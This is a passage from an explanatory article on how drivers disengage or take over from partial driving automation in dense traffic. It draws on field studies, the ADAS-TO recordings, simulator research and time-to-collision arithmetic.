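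In a smaller, newer study, *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) use interviews with 17 FSD users to examine what makes the people supervising these cars vulnerable. They argue that drivers remain legally and morally responsible for what the car does but lack the information, training and control to manage the risk. If they are right, a driver has good reason to take over early even when the car would probably cope, because she will get the blame if it doesn't.

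### Trusting the car and trusting yourself

The usual explanation for these choices is that people compare the automation's ability with their own. In the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated pasteurisation plant and choose between manual and automatic control. The volunteers tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability, and manual control when they trusted themselves more. Nordhoff and De Winter apply the same idea to drivers, who switch the automation off when they think they can handle a manoeuvre more safely than it can.

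Either judgement can be wrong, and Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described the two resulting errors in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation when it isn't reliable enough, as when a driver sleeps with Autopilot on. Disuse is leaving automation off when it would have helped. Switching automation off once isn't necessarily disuse, and neither is switching it off before every junction if the car handles junctions badly.

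A traffic jam can lead the commuter into both errors. Suppose her car follows the van smoothly for forty minutes at 20 km/h, stopping and starting a hundred times. When the road clears and the traffic speeds up to 100 km/h, she trusts the car more than she did that morning. But the car drove smoothly at low speed, behind a vehicle it was already tracking, which is little evidence of what it will do when it reaches a stationary queue at 100 km/h.

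Or suppose that another car cuts in at 15 km/h and hers brakes late and hard. There is room to spare and little danger, but she is startled, switches the system off and drives the rest of the jam herself. If she is tired and tends to follow too closely, this may make her less safe.

The comparison also leaves something out. With partial automation, the commuter isn't choosing between herself and the car. She is choosing between driving by hand and supervising, so the result depends on how well she supervises. In this invented example, she faces 10,000 cut-ins that call for braking:

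| How she drives | Late responses by the car | Share she catches | Late responses that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | – | 5 |
| Automation on, watching closely | 100 | 98% | 2 |
| Automation on, half watching | 100 | 80% | 20 |

A driver whose car makes twenty times as many mistakes as she does is right to think she drives better than it does. But she is still safer with the automation on if she catches more than 95% of the car's mistakes. Even if she knows exactly how good the car is, she can choose badly if she overestimates how closely she watches it.

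### What drivers do on the road

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, so it helps to compare them with recordings. Pnina Gershon and colleagues at MIT (2021) recorded 14 people who each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month. The car had Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free partial automation, which worked on more than 200,000 miles of mapped highway in the United States and Canada (Dalgaard, 2021, *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*).

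Drivers went back and forth between Super Cruise and manual driving, although Gershon had expected them to switch the system on when it became available and leave it on until they left the highway. An article about the research, *MIT study sheds light on how real life* (2021), gives an average of 9.98 transitions per trip and reports that drivers were almost never responding to a perceived risk. They took over for ordinary manoeuvres, especially lane changes, which that version of Super Cruise couldn't make, or because they wanted to drive for a while. General Motors has since added automatic lane changes, so drivers of newer cars may have less need to take over.

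The most detailed record from dense traffic covers ACC alone. For *Resuming manual control or not* (2017), Varotto, Farah and colleagues had 23 BMW employees drive a BMW 5 Series along 35.5 km of the A99 motorway near Munich, during the morning or evening peak in the summer of 2015. None had helped develop the car's ACC, which worked at any speed from a standstill up and offered headways from 1.0 to 2.2 seconds. The researchers told the drivers to use it as they saw fit.

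Varotto and colleagues then examined each second in which ACC was on and the radar had detected a vehicle ahead, leaving out any driver intervention within ten seconds of a lane change. That gave them 23,568 seconds, or about six and a half hours. Drivers switched ACC off 55 times, or about once every 7 minutes. They overrode it by pressing the accelerator about twice as often (106 times, or about once every 4 minutes).

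To separate the influences on these choices, the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates the chance of each action in any given second. The table shows how that chance changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same. The last two rows apply the model's coefficients to round numbers.

| What changes | Chance of switching ACC off | Chance of overriding with the accelerator |
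|---|---|---|
| A vehicle will cut in within 3 seconds | 5.9 times as high | No clear effect |
| A vehicle has just cut in | No clear effect | 2.8 times as high (weak evidence) |
| The car is near an on-ramp | 1.8 times as high | 1.8 times as high |
| An exit is within 1,600 m | 6.7 times as high | No clear effect |
| The car is closing in 10 km/h faster | About 3 times as high | About 40% lower |
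| Headway is 1 second shorter (above 30 km/h) | About 1.5 times as high | No clear effect |

Drivers tended to switch ACC off just before a cut-in and press the accelerator just after one. They may have pressed the accelerator because they disliked how far ACC dropped back to restore the gap. About three-quarters of the overrides happened while the car was slowing down, and nearly half happened within seven seconds of switching ACC on.

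Once the model allowed for speed and closing speed, a shorter headway made drivers more likely to switch ACC off. The average gap to the vehicle ahead was still longer when they switched it off (50 m) than when they left it on (37 m), because they usually switched off at higher speeds, often while still approaching a slower vehicle. Drivers also intervened more at high speed, so this study suggests there would be fewer disengagements per minute in crawling traffic than on a packed motorway that is still moving.

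The result for cut-ins calls for caution because the researchers couldn't observe what drivers expected. They counted the vehicles that cut in during the next three seconds and assumed that drivers had seen them coming. But sometimes the driver may have caused the cut-in by switching ACC off, which slowed her car and left a larger gap for someone to move into. The estimates also rest on only 55 disengagements by colleagues at one company, each of whom drove the route once.

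A later paper, *Modelling decisions of control transitions and target speed* (2018), uses risk allostasis theory to explain why drivers use or override ACC. According to the theory, drivers try to keep the risk and difficulty they feel within a range they find acceptable. If the commuter's car closes in on the van too quickly, she feels more risk than she wants and brakes. If it falls too far behind, driving may feel too easy or too slow, and she presses the accelerator. She can also change the set speed. The range varies between people and from moment to moment, so two drivers in the same car may treat the same gap differently. This fits the Munich results, in which drivers who often switched ACC off also tended to override it often. But she may misjudge the actual risk, as the months of uneventful driving described earlier suggest.

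### When steering cancels the system

How the controls work may also affect whether a driver is willing to step in. The survey in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) covered 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation from Ford, Nissan, General Motors or Tesla. When the driver makes a small steering adjustment within the lane, lane centring stays on in the Ford and Nissan systems but stops in the General Motors and Tesla systems. A Tesla driver then has to switch it back on, while the General Motors system can resume by itself, but only once the driver has returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

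Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat with the automation on. In one, the road was empty. In the others, they were about to pass a pickup towing a trailer, whose wheels were on the lane line. In one of those two, it also weaved in and out of its lane. The table compares owners whose systems stay on with owners whose systems cancel:

| Scene | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep hands off the wheel |
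|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 36% more likely | About the same |
| Pickup on the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Pickup weaving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

These are relative differences, so a drop from 50% to 30% of owners and a drop from 10% to 6% would both count as "40% less likely".

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that drivers may hesitate to steer if they have to reactivate the system every time. This hesitation may come from habit, because most owners believed that their system stayed on when they steered, including many who were wrong. In dense traffic, the commuter might want to move 20 cm away from a lorry beside her. If steering cancels lane centring, she may stay close to the lorry instead.

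The survey can't prove that the design causes the difference. Different makes attract different drivers, and the Ford and Nissan owners were more willing to steer even on an empty road. Hands-free driving is unlikely to explain the result, since each group included one system that allowed it and one that didn't. But people watched a video and predicted what they would do, and they may act differently in a real car.

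### Why disengagements don't measure crashes avoided

In a precautionary disengagement, the driver switches the automation off before anything has gone wrong, for example when approaching roadworks or a busy merge. In a reactive one, the driver responds to something that has already happened, such as the car failing to slow for a vehicle that has cut in. Some disengagements fall in between. A driver who brakes because a car alongside is drifting towards the line is reacting to the drift but acting before the car cuts in.

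The results of two older studies that Varotto and colleagues review seem to conflict on which kind is more common. Viti and colleagues found that drivers ended ACC with light braking in 65–70% of cases, no braking in 20–25%, and hard braking in 5–10%. Xiong and Boyle looked at moments when ACC was already slowing the car and found that drivers took over by braking in 56% of near-crashes and 42% of less serious conflicts, but in only 7% of low-risk situations.

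Both findings can be true because low-risk situations are so much more common. Suppose ACC slows the car 1,000 times, in 20 near-crashes, 80 conflicts and 900 low-risk situations. At Xiong and Boyle's rates, drivers would take over in about 11 of the near-crashes, 34 of the conflicts and 63 of the low-risk situations. More than half of the takeovers would happen when there is little danger, even though drivers are far more likely to take over in any one dangerous situation.

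Even a count of reactive disengagements wouldn't measure how many crashes drivers prevented. When a driver brakes because another car cuts in, nobody knows what would have happened if she hadn't. Her car might have braked a moment later, emergency braking might have stopped it, or the other driver might have pulled back. Some disengagements may also add risk, for instance if the driver brakes hard with someone close behind.

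Precautionary disengagements are even harder to interpret. If the commuter always switches the automation off before a difficult merge, she may be preventing a failure that would have hurt someone, or the automation might have handled the merge without failing. The car's record contains no failure in either case. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews with 26 safety drivers of automated vehicles, who learned to brake, steer or take over early to make up for weaknesses in the software. They also cite the argument that such workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators.

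Switching the automation off early can also make it look better than it is. Field tests found that drivers kept longer headways with ACC on, but Varotto and colleagues point out that drivers in those tests mostly used ACC at medium to high speeds in lighter traffic. If people take over whenever driving gets difficult, the automation operates only in easier conditions, and a simple comparison with manual driving will favour it.

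The number of disengagements also depends on how the controls work. If a driver nudges the wheel twenty times on her way to work, a system that cancels each time will log twenty disengagements, while one that lets her steer will log none. The count may also miss the most serious failures. The driver in San Antonio neither braked nor steered before he hit the stopped Honda, so a count of driver interventions would not include his crash.

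To estimate how many crashes drivers prevented, researchers would have to replay each event in a simulation without the driver's input. They would need the car's sensor data, an accurate copy of its software, and assumptions about what everyone nearby would have done.

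## What happens in the seconds around a takeover?

A takeover starts before the automation switches off and continues afterward. The driver notices something, works out what it means, and presses a pedal or turns the wheel. The automation usually switches off within a fraction of a second of that action. If she was closing in on the vehicle ahead, her time to collision (TTC) often keeps falling for another second or so, because braking takes time to work. In dense traffic, she has more to check before she acts and often has no empty lane to steer into.

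### A takeover step by step

Suppose the commuter is driving at 20 m/s with partial automation on. The van 30 m ahead has slowed to 15 m/s, and her car hasn't responded. The timings below are invented but plausible for an attentive driver.

| Time | Stage | What happens | Gap | Closing speed | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Noticing | She sees that the van is getting closer | 30 m | 5 m/s | 6.0 s |
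| 0.6 s | Understanding | She realises that her car isn't slowing down | 27 m | 5 m/s | 5.4 s |
| 0.9 s | First input | She presses the brake pedal | 25.5 m | 5 m/s | 5.1 s |
| 1.0 s | Disengagement | The automation switches off and the brakes begin to act | 25 m | 5 m/s | 5.0 s |
| 1.5 s | Braking | Her car is now slowing at 3 m/s² | 22.6 m | 4.3 m/s | 5.3 s |
| 2.9 s | Recovery | Both vehicles are doing 15 m/s | 19.6 m | 0 | None |

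Time to collision (TTC) reaches its lowest point, 4.9 seconds, about 0.2 seconds after the automation switches off. The driver does nothing wrong and reacts quickly, braking moderately, but the brakes need a moment to slow the car.

Understanding a problem is a separate step from noticing it and can take much longer. The driver may see the van's brake lights at once but still expect her car to respond. Recovery also takes longer than the table suggests, because once the gap stops shrinking, she may want more than the 1.3 seconds of headway she has, and she needs to know which functions are still on.

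### What the ADAS-TO recordings show

The most detailed public record of these seconds is ADAS-TO, a dataset that Wang and Zhou describe in a November 2026 preprint. It contains 16,446 clips from 364 drivers on 2,585 trips in 99 car models. Each 20-second clip is centered on the moment of disengagement and combines road video with data on speed, pedals, steering and the vehicle ahead.

The recordings come from cars running openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners can add to many cars. Openpilot was controlling the car in about a third of the clips, and in the rest it only recorded while the manufacturer's own system drove. Wang and Zhou made some of the recordings around Tampa, Florida, and openpilot users contributed others.

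In about 60% of the clips, the driver took over to turn, change lanes, or stop at a traffic light or sign, which fits the reasons drivers give for switching automation off. Wang and Zhou excluded these clips, along with unclear cases, and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or continued behind another vehicle. Some of the sorting was a matter of judgement. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, the two sets of labels agreed 79% of the time.

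In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels just over 2 m. This order partly reflects how the cars work, since pressing the brake switches many systems off. In the other 34.4%, the driver first braked or steered when the automation switched off or later. Some of these drivers may have pressed a cancel button first, and some systems may have switched themselves off, but the timing alone can't show whether the driver or the system started the disengagement.

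In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing in on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5% of these cases, the lowest TTC in the five seconds after the switch-off was lower than the lowest in the five seconds before. The share was almost identical (78.4%) in the 994 cases where the car tracked the same vehicle for the full five seconds, so a change of vehicle ahead doesn't explain the drop.

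In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision (TTC) was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Many drivers had already started braking by then, so the 1.2 seconds isn't a measure of how long a typical driver takes to react.

Wang and Zhou also estimated that half the conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five. They counted a conflict as over once, for at least a second, the car had stopped closing in or TTC had returned to its earlier level. They had to estimate because they saw only 1,021 of the 2,031 conflicts end. In 772 of the others, the vehicle ahead disappeared from the data first. It may have left the lane, which would have ended the danger, or the sensors may have failed to track it.

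We can't tell from the 78.5% figure whether drivers make things worse by taking over, because the recordings don't show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. We should also expect TTC to fall in many good takeovers, as the arithmetic of braking shows.

### Why TTC keeps falling after the driver brakes

While the driver is closing in, the gap shrinks, which lowers TTC, but braking reduces the closing speed, which raises it. Wang and Zhou combine the two effects in one equation:

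change in TTC per second = −1 + (gap × relative braking) ÷ (closing speed)²

Relative braking is how much harder the driver's car is slowing than the vehicle ahead. With no relative braking, time to collision (TTC) falls by one second every second. TTC rises only when relative braking exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap.

Avoiding contact takes only half as much, because a driver who brakes steadily needs the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. With a 20 m gap closing at 5 m/s, the two thresholds are:

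- To avoid contact: 5² ÷ (2 × 20) = 0.63 m/s²
- To make TTC rise immediately: 5² ÷ 20 = 1.25 m/s²

Between these values, TTC falls at first even though the driver is already braking hard enough to avoid a crash. The table starts from a TTC of 4 seconds and assumes constant braking.

| Relative braking | TTC after 1 s | TTC after 2 s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 s | 2.0 s | Contact after 4 s at 5 m/s |
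| 0.5 m/s² | 3.4 s | 2.8 s | Contact after 5.5 s at 2.2 m/s |
| 0.9 m/s² | 3.8 s | 3.7 s | Stops closing in with 6.1 m left |
| 1.25 m/s² | 4.2 s | 5.0 s | Stops closing in with 10 m left |
| 2 m/s² | 5.3 s | 14 s | Stops closing in with 13.8 m left |

At 0.9 m/s², TTC falls for nearly two seconds before it recovers, although the driver is never going to hit the van. She has already dealt with the danger, but someone who judged this takeover by its lowest TTC would conclude that the danger increased after she took control.

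These thresholds are for braking relative to the van. If the van is slowing at 2 m/s², she has to brake at 2.63 m/s² to avoid contact and 3.25 m/s² to make TTC rise. If she waits one more second while closing at 5 m/s, the gap shrinks to 15 m and the relative thresholds rise from 0.63 and 1.25 m/s² to 0.83 and 1.67 m/s². That is still gentle braking, so a short delay matters little here. It matters far more when the gap is short and the vehicle ahead is braking hard, as in the earlier cut-in example.

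### The most dangerous cases

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers that looked dangerous because of a low TTC, hard braking, a sudden steering movement or a car far from the middle of its lane. A single case could have more than one label:

| What the reviewers saw | Cases | Share of 749 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead | 323 | 43% |
| Sharp bend | 122 | 16% |
| Large or very close vehicle alongside | 107 | 14% |
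| Sudden cut-in | 82 | 11% |
| Merge, split or change in lane lines | 69 | 9% |
| Lane lines hard to see | 58 | 8% |

In the rapid-closing cases, the median lowest TTC after takeover was 2.5 seconds, and in 40% of them it fell below 2 seconds. Drivers often braked firmly, with a median peak of 3.3 m/s², and 17% braked harder than 5 m/s². A TTC below 2 seconds and braking above 5 m/s² were both among the criteria for choosing clips, so these figures describe the worst takeovers and are a poor guide to ordinary ones.

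In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded data, appeared in it late or didn't match it. The car may have had trouble detecting the vehicle, or there may have been a fault in the recording.

In one example of an approach that a driver interrupted, the system barely slowed the car for most of the way and began braking late. The driver then braked sharply. Two standard models of how people follow other vehicles, given the same data, would have started slowing the car earlier.

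### Predicting a takeover from looming

If drivers step in when the car brakes later than they would, it should be possible to predict some takeovers from the difference. To test this, Wang and Zhou first needed a description of human braking. They took 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds, and fitted a formula based on looming, the closing speed divided by the gap:

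braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × looming ÷ gap^0.22

At a given speed and gap, drivers brake twice as hard when the looming doubles. For the same looming, they brake harder at higher speeds and slightly harder when the gap is shorter. The formula also includes a delay of about a third of a second, part of which comes from the car and the data processing rather than the driver.

At 20 m/s, with a 20 m gap closing at 5 m/s, looming is 0.25 per second and the formula gives braking of about 3.8 m/s². That is six times what the driver needs to avoid contact with a van at constant speed. At 10 m/s, with the same gap and closing speed, the formula gives about 2.3 m/s². Drivers seem to leave a generous margin, which is sensible when the van could brake harder at any moment. When Wang and Zhou tested the formula on drivers it hadn't been fitted to, its predictions of the gap over five seconds were typically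 off by 1.3 m if the motion of the vehicle ahead was known, and by 1.8 m if that motion had to be estimated.

They then applied the formula to the period before takeover. For each moment, they worked out what a human driver would have done over the previous second and compared that with what the automation did. If the real looming was higher, they called the difference excess looming. For example, if the automation closes in 0.2 m/s faster than the human model at a gap of 20 m, the excess is 0.01 per second.

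Each additional 0.01 of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second. This held after adjusting for speed, closing speed, the level of looming, and how fast it was rising. The main analysis covered 1,887 approaches, 308 of which ended in disengagement within three seconds.

Excess looming added very little to prediction, though. A model can be scored by how often it rates a moment just before a disengagement as riskier than a moment that isn't. Random guessing would score 50%. Wang and Zhou's model scored 75.6% without excess looming and 76.5% with it. An alarm set to go off falsely in about 5% of the approaches without a takeover caught 48% of the disengagements, but only 29% at least a second ahead.

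Other formulas for human braking worked about as well, and so did a more flexible model that used only the recent motion of the two vehicles. The result therefore shows that before many takeovers the car was closing in faster than people tend to when they brake for themselves, but it doesn't prove that drivers look only at looming.

### How far the recordings apply to a commuter

ADAS-TO provides limited evidence about driving in heavy traffic. Many of the drivers were volunteers who had installed openpilot, so they probably knew and cared more about driving automation than most owners. Some drivers also contributed far more clips than others. Openpilot was driving in a third of the clips, and it may respond to the driver differently from a factory system.

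The clips also cover all kinds of traffic, from city streets to open motorways, and Wang and Zhou don't give separate results for dense traffic. Without video of the driver, the recordings capture her response only from her first input, so they can't show when she noticed the danger or whether she had been looking at her phone. The paper is a preprint, and there seems to be no peer-reviewed version yet.

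### Takeovers that the car requests

Much of the older research comes from simulators in which conditional automation (Level 3) signals the driver to take over, so researchers can time the response from that request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10%. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what it can do.

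A review of 100 papers found no single takeover time that fits every situation. It cites a 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which the average times from different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer, so an average doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton with no urgent events, individual drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

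Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. In one experiment in the review, the mean takeover time was 2.1 seconds when drivers had 5 seconds and 2.9 seconds when they had 7. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how urgent the situation seems, and a slow response may just mean that the driver used the available time to look around.

A takeover also continues well after the driver's first input. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that earlier studies had recommended with the takeover times in those studies. On average, drivers made their first input after about 2.7 seconds, and the recommended budget left another 6 seconds after that. They point out that a budget can also be too long, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

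A commuter supervising partial automation can't assume that she will need 2.7 seconds to take over. She may be faster, because she should already be watching the road with a foot near the brake. But people in the simulator hear a sound when they have to take over, while she may get no such request and have to discover the problem herself. If she expects the car to handle it, she may never act. A cut-in can also leave her about one second to respond, whereas many simulator studies allow seven.

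### How dense traffic changes a takeover

Two simulator studies in Germany were among the first to test how traffic affects requested takeovers. Radlmayr and colleagues (2014) found that both the traffic and what drivers were doing beforehand affected how well they took over. In dense traffic, drivers who had been doing a visual search task had more collisions than those doing a memory task. Gold and colleagues (2016) had 72 people take over and steer around an obstacle in traffic of 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. With other vehicles present, people took longer, came closer to a collision and crashed more often. A spoken guessing game, which stood in for a phone call, had much less effect.

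Körber and colleagues (2016) measured takeover times in similar conditions, at 120 km/h with a 7-second budget. Liang and colleagues' review gives the averages:

| Drivers | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | 3.5 s |
| Younger, phone conversation | 2.8 s | 3.7 s | 3.7 s |
| Older, no other task | 2.4 s | 3.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Older, phone conversation | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | 3.6 s |

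Across the four groups, drivers took almost a second longer to take over in high traffic density than in low density. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 32 m in that time. The phone conversation added only about 0.15 seconds on average. Most of the increase from traffic came between low and medium density, so a few nearby vehicles may be enough to make drivers check before they steer.

*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used a statistical model to examine many influences together, and also found that surrounding traffic increased takeover time. Its explanation is that drivers need longer to scan the road, pick out the hazards and decide what to do. On an empty motorway, the commuter can steer around a stopped car almost as soon as she sees it, but with vehicles alongside she has to check a mirror, judge a gap and perhaps look over her shoulder.

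When she checks the next lane, she may find no safe gap. Suppose the vehicles there are doing 20 m/s with 30 m between them. If she moves her 4.5 m car into the middle of that space, she has less than 13 m in front and behind, a headway of about 0.6 seconds. If she has already braked to 15 m/s, the driver behind is closing in at 5 m/s and will reach her in about 2.6 seconds. Changing lanes becomes more dangerous the longer she brakes first.

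"High density" in these experiments means a busy motorway that is still flowing freely. At 20 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, there is one vehicle every 50 m, or every 1.5 seconds at 120 km/h. A queue with one vehicle every 10 m has 100 per kilometre and moves much more slowly, so the simulator results are weak evidence of how people take over in a traffic jam.

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) studied why some takeovers go better than others. They tested 57 people in a simulator at Delft in the Netherlands. Each person took over nine times on a two-lane motorway, once for every combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three versions of a memory task. The car beeped seven seconds before it would have reached a crash ahead, and the driver had to press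 a button, take control and change lanes. After the researchers removed faulty runs, 466 takeovers remained.

The researchers used questionnaires and eye movements to measure each driver's situational awareness and spare capacity. Situational awareness is how well a person perceives and understands what is going on. Spare capacity is how capable the driver feels, minus how demanding the task seems. The researchers then tested which of the two helped a computer model predict the driver's performance.

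Drivers with better awareness were quicker to press the button and look back at the road. Spare capacity better predicted how soon they made a deliberate input and how smoothly they drove afterwards. Drivers with less spare capacity took longer to make that input, turned the wheel further, and braked and accelerated harder. A driver can therefore have her eyes on the road and her hands on the wheel before she is ready to decide what to do.

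This fits the idea that dense traffic uses up a driver's capacity, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The models didn't include traffic density as an input, so they don't show how much of the difference came from traffic. Drivers also filled in the questionnaires after each takeover, so someone who had just swerved badly might have rated the task as harder for that reason. The request came only 30 to 60 seconds into each drive, so nobody had time to become bored or complacent. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), which describes an experiment with much the same design, explains that random timing kept drivers from predicting when the request would come, though they still knew to expect one.

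*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the situation on the road can matter more than a side task. Participants took over for either a pedestrian or a stationary crash while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. Takeovers for pedestrians were longer and more variable than those for the crash, and the side tasks had smaller effects than the type of hazard. A pedestrian may stop, turn back or keep walking, so the driver has to keep revising her plan. Drivers in dense traffic face a similar problem when a nearby car might be about to change lanes.

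### Why a fast response can be a bad one

Drivers can take over faster by skipping checks of the traffic around them. Someone who swerves as soon as she hears a warning will have a short takeover time, even if another car is beside her. In the Delft experiment, the drivers who took longest to make a deliberate input also tended to check their side mirrors more. Some of them were probably struggling, but a careful driver should check the mirrors before changing lanes.

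A driver's own impression is also a poor guide to how well a takeover went. Liang and colleagues found that people who spent little time looking at their mirrors, liked taking risks and thought they were good at taking over were more satisfied with their performance.

Researchers disagree about how to score a takeover. Gold and colleagues treated a longer minimum time to collision (TTC) as a sign of quality. According to Liang and colleagues' review, Radlmayr and colleagues later objected that drivers often achieve a longer minimum TTC by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. On a crowded road, abrupt braking can also endanger the people behind.

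### Mistakes drivers make as they take over

**Braking too hard with someone close behind.** Suppose the commuter is doing 20 m/s and another driver is 10 m behind her at the same speed. She takes over and brakes to a stop, and the other driver starts braking one second later. This is how hard that driver must brake to avoid hitting her:

| She brakes at | Gap behind her after 1 s | Closing speed after 1 s | Braking needed by the driver behind |
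|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 8.5 m | 3 m/s | 3.5 m/s² |
| 5 m/s² | 7.5 m | 5 m/s | 6.7 m/s² |
| 7 m/s² | 6.5 m | 7 m/s | 10.8 m/s² |

The last figure is more than most cars can manage. If the van ahead is making an emergency stop, she has to brake hard anyway. But if she was startled and 3 m/s² would have been enough, the extra braking creates a new danger. A driver who recognises the problem a second earlier can usually brake more gently, which also helps the driver behind.

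**Steering too far.** In some cars, the driver has to push against the lane centring before it disengages. When the resistance disappears, she can turn the wheel further than she meant to. If her car has 0.85 m to spare on each side, as in the earlier lane-centring example, a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² takes it over the line in about 0.9 seconds, and 4 m/s² in about 0.65 seconds. She then has to steer back, and may overcorrect. In the ADAS-TO recordings, braking typically peaked soon after the takeover and then faded, while steering remained active for several seconds. A driver who takes over by steering therefore needs to keep watching her position in the lane after the first correction.

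A driver may press the accelerator deliberately, for example because someone is close behind and the automation is slowing for no reason, or by mistake when she wants the brake. Supervising the automation could make this mistake more likely, since her foot may have been on the floor for half an hour and she has to find the brake in a hurry. Pressing the accelerator usually overrides the automation without switching it off, so the display may still show it as active.

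An override ended in a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, at about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit. At the end of the street, where the car had to turn right, it went straight on, crossed a driveway and hit a house, killing a person inside. The driver had minor injuries.

The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press report *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026). *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report from July, also says he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). But the car's data show that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was going more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed.

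Condon reports this as a sign that the software wasn't to blame, but the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. It doesn't say in its account how long the driver had been pressing the pedal or whether he meant to press it. NHTSA is also investigating. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests heavy traffic.

A driver who hits the wrong pedal in a traffic jam is moving more slowly but has very little room. Suppose the commuter is crawling 5 m behind the van at the same speed. If she means to brake but accelerates at 3 m/s² instead, she will hit the van after 1.8 seconds, going about 20 km/h faster than it. In that time, she has to notice that the car is speeding up, realise that her own foot is the cause, and move it to the brake.

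## Is slow, dense traffic a good place to use automation?

Slow, steady motorway traffic is probably one of the safer places to use driving automation, mainly because a mistake at 20 km/h does far less damage than one at 100 km/h. The risk rises where the jam breaks up or re-forms, and where neighbouring lanes move at different speeds. Crash-rate studies of partial automation don't separate congested traffic from other traffic, so this judgement rests mostly on physics and on how drivers behave.

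### The case for using it

A car's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared. At 100 km/h, a car is going five times as fast as at 20 km/h and has 25 times the kinetic energy. The table shows the kinetic energy of an 1,800 kg car.

| Speed | Kinetic energy | Same speed as a fall from | Braking distance at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 28 kJ | 1.6 m | 2 m |
| 60 km/h | 250 kJ | 14 m | 17 m |
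| 100 km/h | 694 kJ | 39 m | 48 m |
| 130 km/h | 1,174 kJ | 66 m | 82 m |

The damage in a crash depends on the difference in speed between the vehicles. A car doing 100 km/h that hits one doing 80 does roughly the same damage at first contact as a car doing 20 that hits a stopped one. In a jam where nothing exceeds 20 km/h, the speeds of vehicles going the same way can't differ by more than 20 km/h. On a packed but moving motorway the difference is usually small too, until somebody stops. Low speed protects people inside cars much better than it protects a motorcyclist riding between the lanes.

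Stop-and-go driving is also tedious, and a machine follows the van as consistently on the hundredth restart as on the first. Huanqiu's *中国自动驾驶迎来历史性突破,首批L3级车型获准上路* (2025), a Chinese news report, claims that automating driving in this kind of traffic would greatly reduce fatigue, but cites no measurements. The claim is plausible for a driver who is allowed to look away. With partial automation she still has to supervise, which some of the Tesla users in Nordhoff's interviews found more tiring than driving.

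Motorways help because they exclude most crossing traffic. American interstates accounted for 26% of miles driven in 2021 but 10% of crashes, according to Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?* They had about a third as many crashes per mile as other roads. A jam on a city street doesn't have this advantage, since a pedestrian may step out between two stationary vans.

### The case against

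Cut-ins were the most common problem in AAA's test, and a low speed doesn't give the car more time to deal with them. Suppose the commuter is doing 20 km/h when another car enters 4 m ahead at 15 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s². If her car can brake at 8 m/s², it has to start braking within about 0.8 seconds to avoid a collision, much the same as in the earlier example at 60 km/h. If neither she nor her car brakes, the cars collide after 1.1 seconds, with hers still doing 20 km/h. She is as likely to brake too late as on the faster road, but the collision will probably cause only minor damage.

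A phone is probably more tempting when the car is barely moving. A driver who looks away for five seconds at 20 km/h travels 28 m. With a headway of 1.5 seconds, the gap to the car ahead is about 8 m, so she covers more than three times that gap without looking, even though the distance feels harmless. The ratio is the same at 100 km/h with the same headway. Going slowly makes a crash less severe, but short gaps cancel out much of its other benefit.

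The end of a jam may be the worst time to use automation. If the road clears and the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it goes from 20 to 100 km/h in about 15 seconds, and a driver who relaxed in the slow traffic may still be reading. Partial automation that works at all speeds stays on as the car speeds up, so it may not alert the driver to the change.

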